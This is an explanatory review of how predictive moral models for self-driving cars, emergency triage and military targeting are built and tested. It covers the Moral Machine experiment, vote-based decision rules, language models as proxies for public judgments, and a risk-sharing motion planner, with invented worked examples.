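# Predictive moral decision-making in self-driving cars, emergency triage and military systems: can it be done, and how is it tested?

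## What a predictive moral model is, and three ways to test one

A predictive moral model is software that predicts, from a description of a situation, which choice a given person or group would make or endorse, or which choice a given rule would require or permit. It might predict whom the public would want a self-driving car to spare in an unavoidable crash, which casualty a particular army medic would treat first, or whether the laws of war permit a strike on a given building. Research on these models is part of machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to make software behave in morally acceptable ways.

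Engineers can write a rule or theory into the software by hand, which Tolmeijer et al. (2020) call the top-down approach in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They can also train the software on labelled examples (bottom-up) or mix the two. Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) took the top-down approach in *ApplE*. They worked with an applied ethicist to code ethical theories, agents, actions and consequences into a formal vocabulary, then used logical rules to mark an action as right, wrong or grey. They distrust the crowd-sourced judgments that many bottom-up models rely on because, in their view, these data do not reliably reflect practical ethical reasoning.

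Self-driving cars, emergency triage and military targeting belong in one study because all three involve urgent choices that distribute serious harm.

### Predicting outcomes and predicting judgments

Who will die and who should be saved first are different questions, and a model can be good at answering one and useless at the other. Many systems need both a model that forecasts a future event and one that forecasts a human judgment. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Ground(less) Truth*, a study of what decision-support software actually predicts.

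In an invented case, a van has left the road and hurt two people, and one medic has reached them. The driver is bleeding heavily from the leg, and the passenger is struggling to breathe. The medic carries a tablet whose software estimates each person's chance of survival and then forecasts whom this medic would treat first, given those estimates. The estimates are as follows.

| | Chance of survival if treated first | Chance of survival if treated second |
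|---|---|---|
| Driver | 90% | 60% |
| Passenger | 40% | 10% |

The expected number of survivors is 1 whether the medic starts with the passenger (0.4 + 0.6) or the driver (0.9 + 0.1), so even a perfect forecast of outcomes doesn't determine whom to treat first. A medic who prioritizes the person nearest death would start with the passenger, while one who prioritizes the person with the best chance of survival would start with the driver.

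The software can get either the survival estimates or the medic's priorities wrong. Suppose the driver's true chance of survival if made to wait is 40%, not 60%. Starting with the passenger then gives 0.8 expected survivors, compared with 1 for starting with the driver, so the software recommends the worse option even though it has the medic's priorities right. Or suppose the survival estimates are right, but the software learned its priorities from medics who favour the patient most likely to survive. It will then advise this medic to start with the driver, which goes against the medic's own view of triage.

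Errors in the medical estimates are common, especially at a distance. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of drone swarms in disaster response, cites an experiment in which heart-rate readings from a drone were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed completely in a third of recordings.

An outcome model can also fail in a subtler way, by accurately predicting the wrong outcome. For example, developers want to know a patient's medical need, but no database records it, so they train the model on the cost of the patient's past care. Guerdan and colleagues point to a documented case in which a poorly chosen stand-in produced racial disparities in access to health resources. They recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which involves imagining that the model predicts its target perfectly and asking what worries remain. In the van crash, perfect predictions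 would still leave open the question of whom to treat first.

### Where the moral choices sit

Deployed systems seldom meet a dilemma as open as this one. Tolmeijer et al. observe that runaway trolleys are very rare in ordinary life and that, in many domains, lay people and experts largely agree on what counts as decent behaviour. They infer that how hard it is to grade a moral machine may matter little in practice, provided that designers keep the machine to mundane tasks. That is somewhat reassuring for a car on a quiet street, but much less so for triage, where the routine task is to deal with needs that exceed the available time, staff or equipment.

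Choosing a system's settings involves moral choices, even if the system never faces a dilemma. A car's speed as it approaches a parked van determines the risk to a child who steps out from behind it. The threshold at which software flags a patient as urgent determines who waits. In military targeting, the confidence score required to put a building on a target list affects how many homes are listed by mistake, and the default action determines what happens when an operator is too busy to answer a prompt. The engineers who choose these settings may be trying to reduce false alarms or keep traffic moving, and would not call their work ethics.

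Longo describes how choices such as alert thresholds, map scales and icons direct an operator's attention and imply a default course of action, and how over time they become part of training and standard procedure. One of Longo's examples is the Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol for sorting casualties from a drone, whose rules are set before any human supervisor looks at a screen. It ranks people by major bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life. It gives instructions through one-way audio, so a deaf casualty could plausibly seem unresponsive. Its designers also added a "violet" category for people who seem to be dead, because they held that nobody can ethically declare a death remotely.

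A fixed threshold repeatedly determines the same kind of choice as a predictive moral model, so the same tests apply to it.

### Agreement, rule and outcome

An **agreement test** scores a model by how often its choices match human judgments. The test data are descriptions of cases with answers from a chosen group of people, and those answers are the ground truth, meaning they count as correct. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) describes an early version, the "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. Scoring against a reference answer is now the usual method for language models. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of these models and finds that 52 compare the model's judgments with a reference standard.

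Back at the roadside, the software recommends the passenger. The medic, asked before looking at the tablet, also says the passenger. The software passes. (The order of asking matters. A medic who has already seen the recommendation may simply be agreeing with it.)

An agreement test doesn't show whether the people were right. Tolmeijer et al. note that until a century and a half ago much of the world agreed that slavery was acceptable, and that experts in ethics are deeply divided too. In triage there is often no agreed right answer. People also answer the same question differently on different days, so every predictor has a consistency ceiling below 100%. A high score may also fail to carry over to new situations. Haas and colleagues, whose road-map for testing moral competence is summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), describe a "facsimile problem",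 the difficulty of telling whether a language model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Copying is acceptable if the aim is only to predict, but a copied pattern is likely to fail on a case unlike those it came from.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a benchmark presupposes a ground truth, that even experts disagree sharply about whether ethics has one, and that current methods would fail even if it did, because training examples differ from real-world conditions. The argument about ground truth is strong against reading an agreement score as a measure of how ethical a machine is. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the software predicts what a particular medic would do, since what the medic said is a matter of fact. The mismatch between training examples and the real world weakens both claims.

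A **rule test** scores a model by whether its choices comply with a stated law, protocol or principle. The tester needs a rule precise enough to apply and a record of each situation and choice, but doesn't have to poll anyone, because the written rule is the ground truth. Suppose the ambulance service's protocol tells crews to stop heavy bleeding before they treat anything else. The software fails this test because it sent the medic to the passenger.

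One advantage of rules is that engineers can sometimes check compliance exhaustively. A model checker is a program that can work through a system's possible behaviours and confirm that all of them meet a specification. But the specification itself can be wrong or incomplete. Dyoub and Lisi give the example of a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot uses six rules to grade the risk to the patient, based on the severity of her illness and her mental state, and then to decide whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. A structural check found no gaps, loops or redundancies in the rules, but comparing them with a reference model discussed with medical experts showed that they ignored the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine. After the rules were repaired, one of two trial inferences still had a confidence of 0.64, when the reference model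 required more than 0.70. The law has larger gaps, and Tolmeijer et al. note that it doesn't cover most everyday moral questions, although they think it suits fields such as weapons, where detailed rules exist.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why a model can achieve either agreement or compliance without the other. Let *q* be a moral question, *j* a judgment on it and π a population. Predicting the population's judgments means estimating the distribution *P*(*j* | *q*, π). Applying a norm means taking a theory *T* and producing a judgment *j* with a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the relevant features of the case. A model can match the distribution without having a valid *r*. It can also derive its answer correctly from *T* and diverge from the population, whenever the population disagrees with *T*. In the van crash, π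 is one medic and *T* is the protocol, and the two disagree.

Their definition requires more than most rule tests do, because a model may comply by luck, and a tester who sees only its choice cannot tell. Kierans and colleagues also show that some researchers confuse the two problems. One benchmark for language models defines moral reasoning partly as the application of principles, then scores the models with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of which concerns people find morally salient. A model that treats harm as salient has not shown that it can tell which action would be wrong, since a utilitarian and a Kantian both care about harm but can disagree about which action is wrong.

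An **outcome test** scores a model by what happened to people, usually compared with what would have happened under another decision-maker. The ground truth consists of facts about deaths, injuries or delays, so the tester needs follow-up on everyone affected, including those who had to wait. In the van crash, the software appears to pass because the passenger survives, as does the driver, who kept a belt tight around the leg until the medic was free.

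The same recommendation matched the medic's decision, broke the protocol and saved the patient. A service that is accountable for its protocol has reason to withdraw the software, while the medic has reason to keep it. More facts about the crash would not settle which result should take priority. That depends on what the software is for, which somebody has to decide.

### What would have happened otherwise

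The good outcome is also weaker evidence for the recommendation than it looks. If the two people's fates are independent, the survival estimates imply that when the medic starts with the passenger, both people live in 24% of cases (0.4 × 0.6) and both die in another 24% (0.6 × 0.4). An outcome test on this single crash would therefore be as likely to fail the recommendation as to give it full marks, even though the advice is the same in both cases.

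A fairer test compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the medic had chosen differently. If the medic starts with the driver, both people live in 9% of cases and both die in 9%. Those figures come from the estimates, though, and nobody will ever observe the result of the choice the medic didn't make. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as a general defect of outcome data, because the record holds a result only for the option that somebody chose. Courts, for example, learn about re-arrest before trial only for defendants whom a judge released on bail. The problem is worse when the decision-maker knew something that the software did not. If medics tend to pick patients who look stronger than their readings suggest, those patients will do well partly for that reason, and standard statistical corrections cannot fully remove the distortion.

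The kind of evidence determines how much of the counterfactual a tester can recover. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of described cases with stored answers or scoring rules. It is cheap to run, repeatable and well suited to agreement and rule tests, but it has no outcomes, because nothing happens after the model answers. Its cases also tend to be simplified, with the morally relevant details already selected. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used static cases, 37 used artificial dilemmas and only 14 used cases found in the real world. By their assessment, only one paper required the model to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, as the roadside tablet would have to do every time.

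In a **simulation**, a modelled world carries on after each choice. The tester can run the van crash both ways and compare the outcomes, but both outcomes depend on the model and reflect its mistakes. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) treats simulation as a first-level check, useful because studies with people are expensive to run at scale. According to the paper, a system's ethical implications become apparent when evaluators watch it in actual human environments.

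A **replay test** applies a decision rule to past records to see whom it would have favoured. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) tested New York State's ventilator guidelines this way, using a simulation built on patient data. Ideal guidelines would withhold ventilators only from patients who would die even with one, but New York's misidentified some of those patients. This error could be found because the records show how patients fared on a ventilator, though not how the same patients would have fared without one.

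**Observation in live use** provides the only evidence about a system as people actually use it, with real stakes and in messy conditions. But the system changes the results by which its owners judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic that wants to reduce over-treatment, because the treatment has severe side-effects, and uses predicted outcomes to decide who receives it. Patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited, lose the treatment and do worse, while patients who gain nothing from it still receive it. The model is good at separating good prognoses from bad ones before deployment, and it appears just as good afterwards, because the patients it marked as likely to do badly now do badly. A clinic that monitored only the model's accuracy would see nothing wrong. To detect the harm, it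 would have to compare its patients with similar patients whose doctors followed a different policy.

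## The Moral Machine: predicting how the public would choose in a crash

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016 to find out whom people would want a self-driving car to spare in an unavoidable crash. Each visitor saw two pictures of a car with failed brakes. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed a different group. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people had made 39.61 million choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results for 233 countries and territories.

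The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned who was at risk: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or elderly, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status. The three situational factors were whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was fully random, and the other 12 included two for each of the six factors about who was at risk. The software set the situational factors at random, so the elderly, for example, were no more likely than the young to be jaywalking. It could generate about 26 million dilemmas, and a visitor almost never saw the same one twice, so the data can't be used to measure how consistently one person answers.

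Participants chose to visit the site rather than being selected as a sample, and after each session the site offered them a summary of their choices to share on social media. Most of those who filled in an optional survey about themselves were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

### Measuring one factor at a time

Awad and colleagues summarised the votes with the **average marginal component effect** (AMCE), the change in the probability that voters spare a group when one factor changes, averaged over everything else that varies. For age it is

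AMCE(age) = P(spare the group, if young) − P(spare the group, if elderly).

Suppose 200 voters each judge one crash in which a self-driving car can save either a young group or an elderly group. For half of the voters, the car must swerve to save the young, and for the other half it must stay on course to save them.

| What the car must do to save the young | Votes to spare the young | Votes to spare the elderly |
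|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 80 | 20 |
| Swerve | 60 | 40 |

Voters spared the young in 140 of 200 cases (0.70) and the elderly in 60 (0.30), so the AMCE for age is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In the same votes, they kept the car on course 120 times (80 in the first row and 40 in the second) and made it swerve 80 times, so the AMCE for inaction is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

An AMCE is an average across voters, but it is easy to misread as a share of them. A value of 0.40 could mean that every voter tends to spare the young, or that 40% of voters always spare them while the rest choose at random. An AMCE also averages over circumstances. In the table, the gap between young and elderly is 0.60 when the car can stay on course and 0.20 when it must swerve.

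In the real data, the AMCE for age was 0.49. If each dilemma that tested age set a young group against an elderly one, voters spared the young about three times in four. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and sparing more lives over fewer. Voters also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The characters they spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman.

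To compare cultures, the researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their AMCEs were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern voters also cared more about sparing women and fit people, and less about sparing humans over pets. Voters in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. In countries with more economic inequality, voters gave more weight to social status.

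Differences between demographic groups were smaller. The researchers analysed survey answers from 492,921 people and found that none of the preferences reversed when they split people by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for instance, but women did so more strongly. Leaving out a person's country would therefore reduce the accuracy of a model of public choice more than leaving out their sex or income.

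### From votes to a decision rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 votes from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors to build a predictive moral model that can choose what a car should do, which a list of nine averages can't. They meant it only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

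They began by fitting a utility function to each voter. The software describes each possible outcome as a list of 23 numbers, *x*, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total. Voter *i* has a matching list of weights, β*ᵢ*, and the average utility of an outcome to that voter is the weighted sum β*ᵢ* · *x*. Since people don't always choose the option they usually favour, the model adds random noise to each utility. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

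P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β*ᵢ* · (*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It converts a utility gap of 0 into a 50% chance and a gap of 1 into an 84% chance. For each voter, the software looks for the weights that make that voter's actual answers most probable.

A car has a split second to act and can't run 1.3 million voter models. So the researchers averaged all the weights into a single list in advance. In a crash, the car would use the averaged weights to compute the utility of each available outcome and choose the outcome with the highest utility.

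Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters for the electorate described by the averaged model. The outcome with the highest average utility wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

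The proof doesn't cover the averaging itself, which can change the result because it gives extra weight to intense preferences rather than counting each voter equally. If two voters each prefer option A to option B by a utility gap of 1 and a third prefers B by a gap of 3, the averaged gap is (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or about −0.33, so the car chooses B. If the three modelled voters cast ballots instead, the first two would each choose A with a probability of 84% and the third almost never would, so A would win with an expected share of 56%.

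Using the Moral Machine data, the researchers compared the car's choice with the winner of a simulated election among the individual voter models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is a strong result for the shortcut, but both sides of the comparison come from the same fitted models, so the score can stay high even if those models describe the voters inaccurately.

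Noothigattu and colleagues did not check whether their voter models correctly predicted real people's choices. They explain that nobody knows which outcome the 1.3 million voters would have chosen together in a given dilemma, so there was nothing to compare with. They could have hidden some of each person's votes and tried to predict them, but they report no such test. They did check the fitting step on invented voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and 30 answers per voter, the fitted models picked the outcome the group would have chosen 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, closer to the Moral Machine's 23, the figure fell to 74.6%.

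Real visitors had given only about 14 answers each, too few to pin down 23 weights. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too few for accurate voter models, and they cite later work in which Richard Kim and others improved predictions of individual Moral Machine votes by also using other voters' answers to fit each voter's model. Some visitors may also have been poorly informed or answered in haste. The researchers expect much of that noise to cancel out when the models are combined, which is plausible for predicting the group's choice but not any one person's. In another project, a food charity in Pittsburgh had its staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations compare possible destinations for donations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models fitted to their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. So the method can predict people's choices well when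 they are better informed and answer more questions than the Moral Machine's visitors did.

### Language models as stand-ins for the public

A language model is trained on a great deal of what people write about right and wrong, so it might predict the public's choices without any votes. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested this on 75 configurations of models with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. Some configurations differed only in whether the model's extended reasoning, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, was switched on. Takemoto generated 10,000 dilemmas from the nine factors and gave all of them to the standard models, but only the first 5,000 to the reasoning models, which are slower.

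He then computed nine AMCEs for each model, as if it were a population of voters, and measured how far they lay from the nine human ones:

*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²],

where *m* stands for the model's AMCEs and *h* for the human ones. A model that matched the public on eight factors and was off by 0.3 on age would have a distance of 0.3. One that was off by 0.3 on all nine would have a distance of 0.9.

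Larger models' choices were closer to the public's. Distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.50), and small models were much more erratic than large ones.

Extended reasoning also brought models' choices closer to the public's, mostly in small models. Taken at face value, Takemoto's fitted coefficients imply that reasoning cut the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, by 9% at 100 billion and not at all at 1,000 billion. Release date made no detectable difference after he controlled for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to appear. He also had to use published estimates of size for the proprietary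 GPT and Claude models.

Takemoto's data suggest that larger models come closer to the average preferences of a mostly Western group of website visitors. This is a narrower claim than his conclusion that larger models offer more reliable moral judgment, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how a shorter distance from those averages relates to better judgment in practice. Many patterns of choice can also produce the same nine averages, so a model could match all nine and still disagree with people about a particular crash.

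Carmakers and regulators might want to predict the choices of a particular public instead of a global average. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer as personas such as a woman, someone with a PhD or a very religious person. They tested 14 personas in seven opposed pairs and compared each persona's AMCEs with those of the matching human group. All three models have since been superseded, so the results are now of historical interest.

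| Model | No persona | Closest persona | Furthest persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.71 (older) | 1.16 (progressive) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.69 (Eastern) | 1.08 (conservative) |
| Llama 2 | 1.23 | 1.10 (Western) | 1.32 (younger) |

*Distance from the matching human group's AMCEs, or from all participants' where there is no persona. Lower is closer.*

GPT-4o did worst with political personas. Conservative and progressive humans answered the Moral Machine in much the same way, but GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. The conservative persona favoured people of higher social status, and the progressive one favoured people of lower status. None of the human groups showed this reversal. GPT-4o seems to have caricatured each side. If the baseline distance is a fair guide, it would have predicted progressives' choices better without the persona.

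Developers can also change a model's choices directly. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on solutions to simple economic games. The solutions for one version served the player's own interest, while those for the other also took into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions then endorsed cars that save more lives. When the researchers asked about buying such a car, the self-interested version gave less favorable answers if family members would be at risk, while the other version's answers did not change. Predicting what people want from other people's cars is separate from predicting what they would buy for themselves, and the Moral Machine covered only what the car should do.

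### Should a car follow the vote?

Awad and colleagues make a practical case for collecting the data, but they never proposed that carmakers simply obey the results. Somebody has to settle the rules before a crash, and if the public finds them repugnant, people may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, which would forfeit whatever safety the cars could bring. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no priority should know in advance that it will face a backlash when a car kills one. Noothigattu and colleagues go further and argue that a model of society's preferences is a reasonable substitute for the correct principles until philosophers agree on them.

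All of this assumes that the votes reflect what people want. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine forced people to discriminate. Visitors had to choose between men and women, for example, and could not answer that the car should ignore sex. Bigman and Gray asked people in the United States and Britain directly how cars should be programmed. Of those given only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% of those who could also choose to treat both equally did so.

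In their published response, *Reply to*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that an equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, 92.6% still chose this option for sex and 84.7% for social status. But Awad and colleagues noted that the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For lawfulness, the equality option lost its majority, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

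The reply also included unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after their 13 dilemmas. There was one slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. They still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness, social status, swerving and whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers. In the dilemmas, however, the same people had favoured high-status characters. Awad and colleagues concede that the dilemmas may have measured a bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

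The slider results are weaker evidence on age than they seem, because the website set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had spared the young began with the slider already on that side. Still, the two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Neither has evidence that people want cars to weigh social status, and both found that equal treatment was the most common answer on sex and fitness when people could choose it. They disagree about age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment and most slider users did not. This difference matters for policy because the German government's ethics commission had already called for a ban on distinctions by age or any other personal feature.

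People who seek out a website about driverless cars may also differ from everyone else. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample is unrepresentative and that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as final. When they reweighted the American answers to match the country's mix of age, sex, income and education, all the preferences kept their direction and order except the one between pedestrians and passengers, which was among the weakest. Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as an interest in technology. Bigman and Gray inadvertently provided better support for the results. When they forced a choice on samples selected to resemble the American and British populations, their results closely matched the Moral Machine's. Self-selection therefore probably distorted the results less than the missing option did, at least in those two countries.

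Even if the survey were perfect, its dilemmas would differ from real crashes, because visitors knew for certain who everyone was and who would die. A real car has only sensor readings and estimates, and its sensors can't detect that a pedestrian is an executive. Awad and colleagues call their assumption of certainty "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Bigman and Gray add that ignoring personal features is closer to what cars can currently do. Even then, the number of people in a group and their chances of survival would be uncertain. A car might have to choose between a 30% risk to one person and a 10% risk to three. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 either way, and the Moral Machine votes don't show which option people prefer. Noothigattu and colleagues list the absence of probabilities and degrees of harm among the limitations of their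 model.

Finally, the public may be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues say that their system can make "credible" decisions, but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a credible decision is not necessarily ethical. One reply, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote from earlier work, is that combining many people's views cancels out their individual mistakes. This is true if the mistakes are random, but averaging does not remove a bias that most voters share, and the preference for saving high-status people appears to be such a bias.

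Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The votes might well have shown a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that cars should act on it. The designers left race out, which *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* treats as an ethical choice. The choice seems right, but the designers made it without a vote. Anyone who would overrule the public on race accepts that some principle should override the vote, and then has to explain why that principle doesn't also cover sex, status and age.

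## A motion planner that distributes crash risk, tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios

A self-driving car's motion planner is the software that sets the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Long before a crash becomes unavoidable, its choices affect how much danger each person nearby will face. For example, when the car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving away from the lorry lowers the risk to the car's passengers but raises the risk to the cyclist.

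*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a motion planner meant to share these risks fairly. The team, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), based the planner on ethical principles instead of votes and included the probabilities and degrees of harm that the Moral Machine left out. The planner is a top-down predictive moral model that uses a weighted mix of principles to compute a path for a given traffic situation.

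Carmakers have a commercial reason to build planners that favour their customers. In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) cites research in which people agreed that a car should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. A company that sold people what they preferred could shift risk onto pedestrians and cyclists.

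### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

As the car drives, the planner generates many candidate paths by varying how far the car moves sideways and its final speed, and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, heading for a collision, too risky, and valid. It then calculates a penalty score for each path in the best level that contains any paths, follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, and starts again. In the thesis version, each path covers two seconds, or about 28 metres at 50 km/h.

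The risk to a road user is

*R* = *p* × *H*,

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm the collision would do to that road user, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6 gives a risk of 0.012.

To estimate *p*, a neural network predicts where each of the other road users is most likely to go, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around that prediction. The planner then works out how much of the spread overlaps the space the car will occupy. For *H*, it first calculates how sharply a collision with road user B would change the velocity of road user A:

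Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root is the speed at which the two meet, and the fraction determines A's share of the jolt. If a 1,500-kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist takes 94% of the change and the car takes 6%. The harm is then

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area)),

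an S-shaped curve that climbs towards 1 as the jolt gets stronger. It represents the probability of an injury at level 3 or above on a standard medical scale. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The value of *c*_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

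Risk varies along a path, so the planner uses the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole path. It doesn't add up the risks at each moment, because they may all concern the same possible collision.

A car that had to avoid all risk could never move, so the planner has a **maximum acceptable risk**. Geisslinger and colleagues compare this to a speed limit, which also trades safety against traffic flow. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum, the car stays behind. To check a path against the maximum, the planner combines the car's own risks from different road users using 1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)…, so two risks of 0.01 combine to 0.0199. The planner ranks valid paths by comfort and progress as well as risk. If there are no valid paths, it ranks the remaining paths by risk alone.

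### Four principles in one cost function

The risk part of the cost combines four principles, each of which has its own cost *J*. The weights *w* determine how much each principle matters. Geisslinger and colleagues write it as

*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R.

The **Bayes principle** favours the lowest total risk. Its cost is the average risk across all *n* road users:

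*J*_B = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*.

A low total can hide a very high risk to one person, so the **equality principle** penalises differences. Its cost is the average gap in risk between two road users, taken over every pair:

*J*_E = Σ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

The **maximin principle**, which the team takes from John Rawls's theory of justice, gives priority to whoever could end up worst off. It considers only the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely:

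*J*_M = (max *H*ᵢ)^γ.

The exponent γ is at least 1. Since harm never exceeds 1, a larger γ shrinks this cost. Otherwise, it would be far larger than the costs multiplied by a small probability.

The **responsibility principle** discounts the risk to people who helped to create it:

*J*_R = Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ runs from 0 for no responsibility up to, but not including, 1. The minus sign in the overall formula makes this a discount.

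In an invented case, the car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches in the other lane. It can squeeze past the cyclist or move out towards the oncoming car. Squeezing past has a 2% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.6 to the cyclist and none to anyone in the car. Moving out has a 1.5% chance of hitting the oncoming car, with a harm of 0.5 to the one person in each car. No other collision is possible, nobody is to blame, and γ is 10.

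| | Squeeze past | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.012 | 0 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Bayes cost | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Equality cost | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Maximin cost | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **0.018** | **0.011** |

Giving the principles equal weights doesn't give them equal influence. The car moves out when the weights are equal and squeezes past when only the Bayes principle counts, but its choice doesn't change until the Bayes weight is about eight times each of the others. The exponent γ matters just as much. If it were 1, the maximin costs would be 0.6 and 0.5, far larger than everything else in the table.

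Suppose the oncoming driver has strayed over the centre line, and the planner sets that driver's responsibility at 0.5. If the planner averages the discount for responsibility over the three road users, as it does the Bayes cost, the Bayes cost of moving out falls from 0.005 to 0.00375. Even a planner that follows only the Bayes principle would then move out and put the driver at risk.

But the printed formula doesn't divide the discount by the number of road users. It gives the oncoming driver a Bayes cost of 0.0025 and a discount of 0.00375, so raising that driver's risk would lower the total. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. That holds in general only if the discount is also averaged.

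A road user can be responsible for a collision because they broke traffic rules, drove a heavy vehicle or had more room to avoid it, as the rear driver usually does in a rear-end crash. To detect rule-breaking, the planner maps the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the planner treats the cyclist as responsible. It can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who has run into the road to escape an attacker, and the researchers accept that some such errors are unavoidable.

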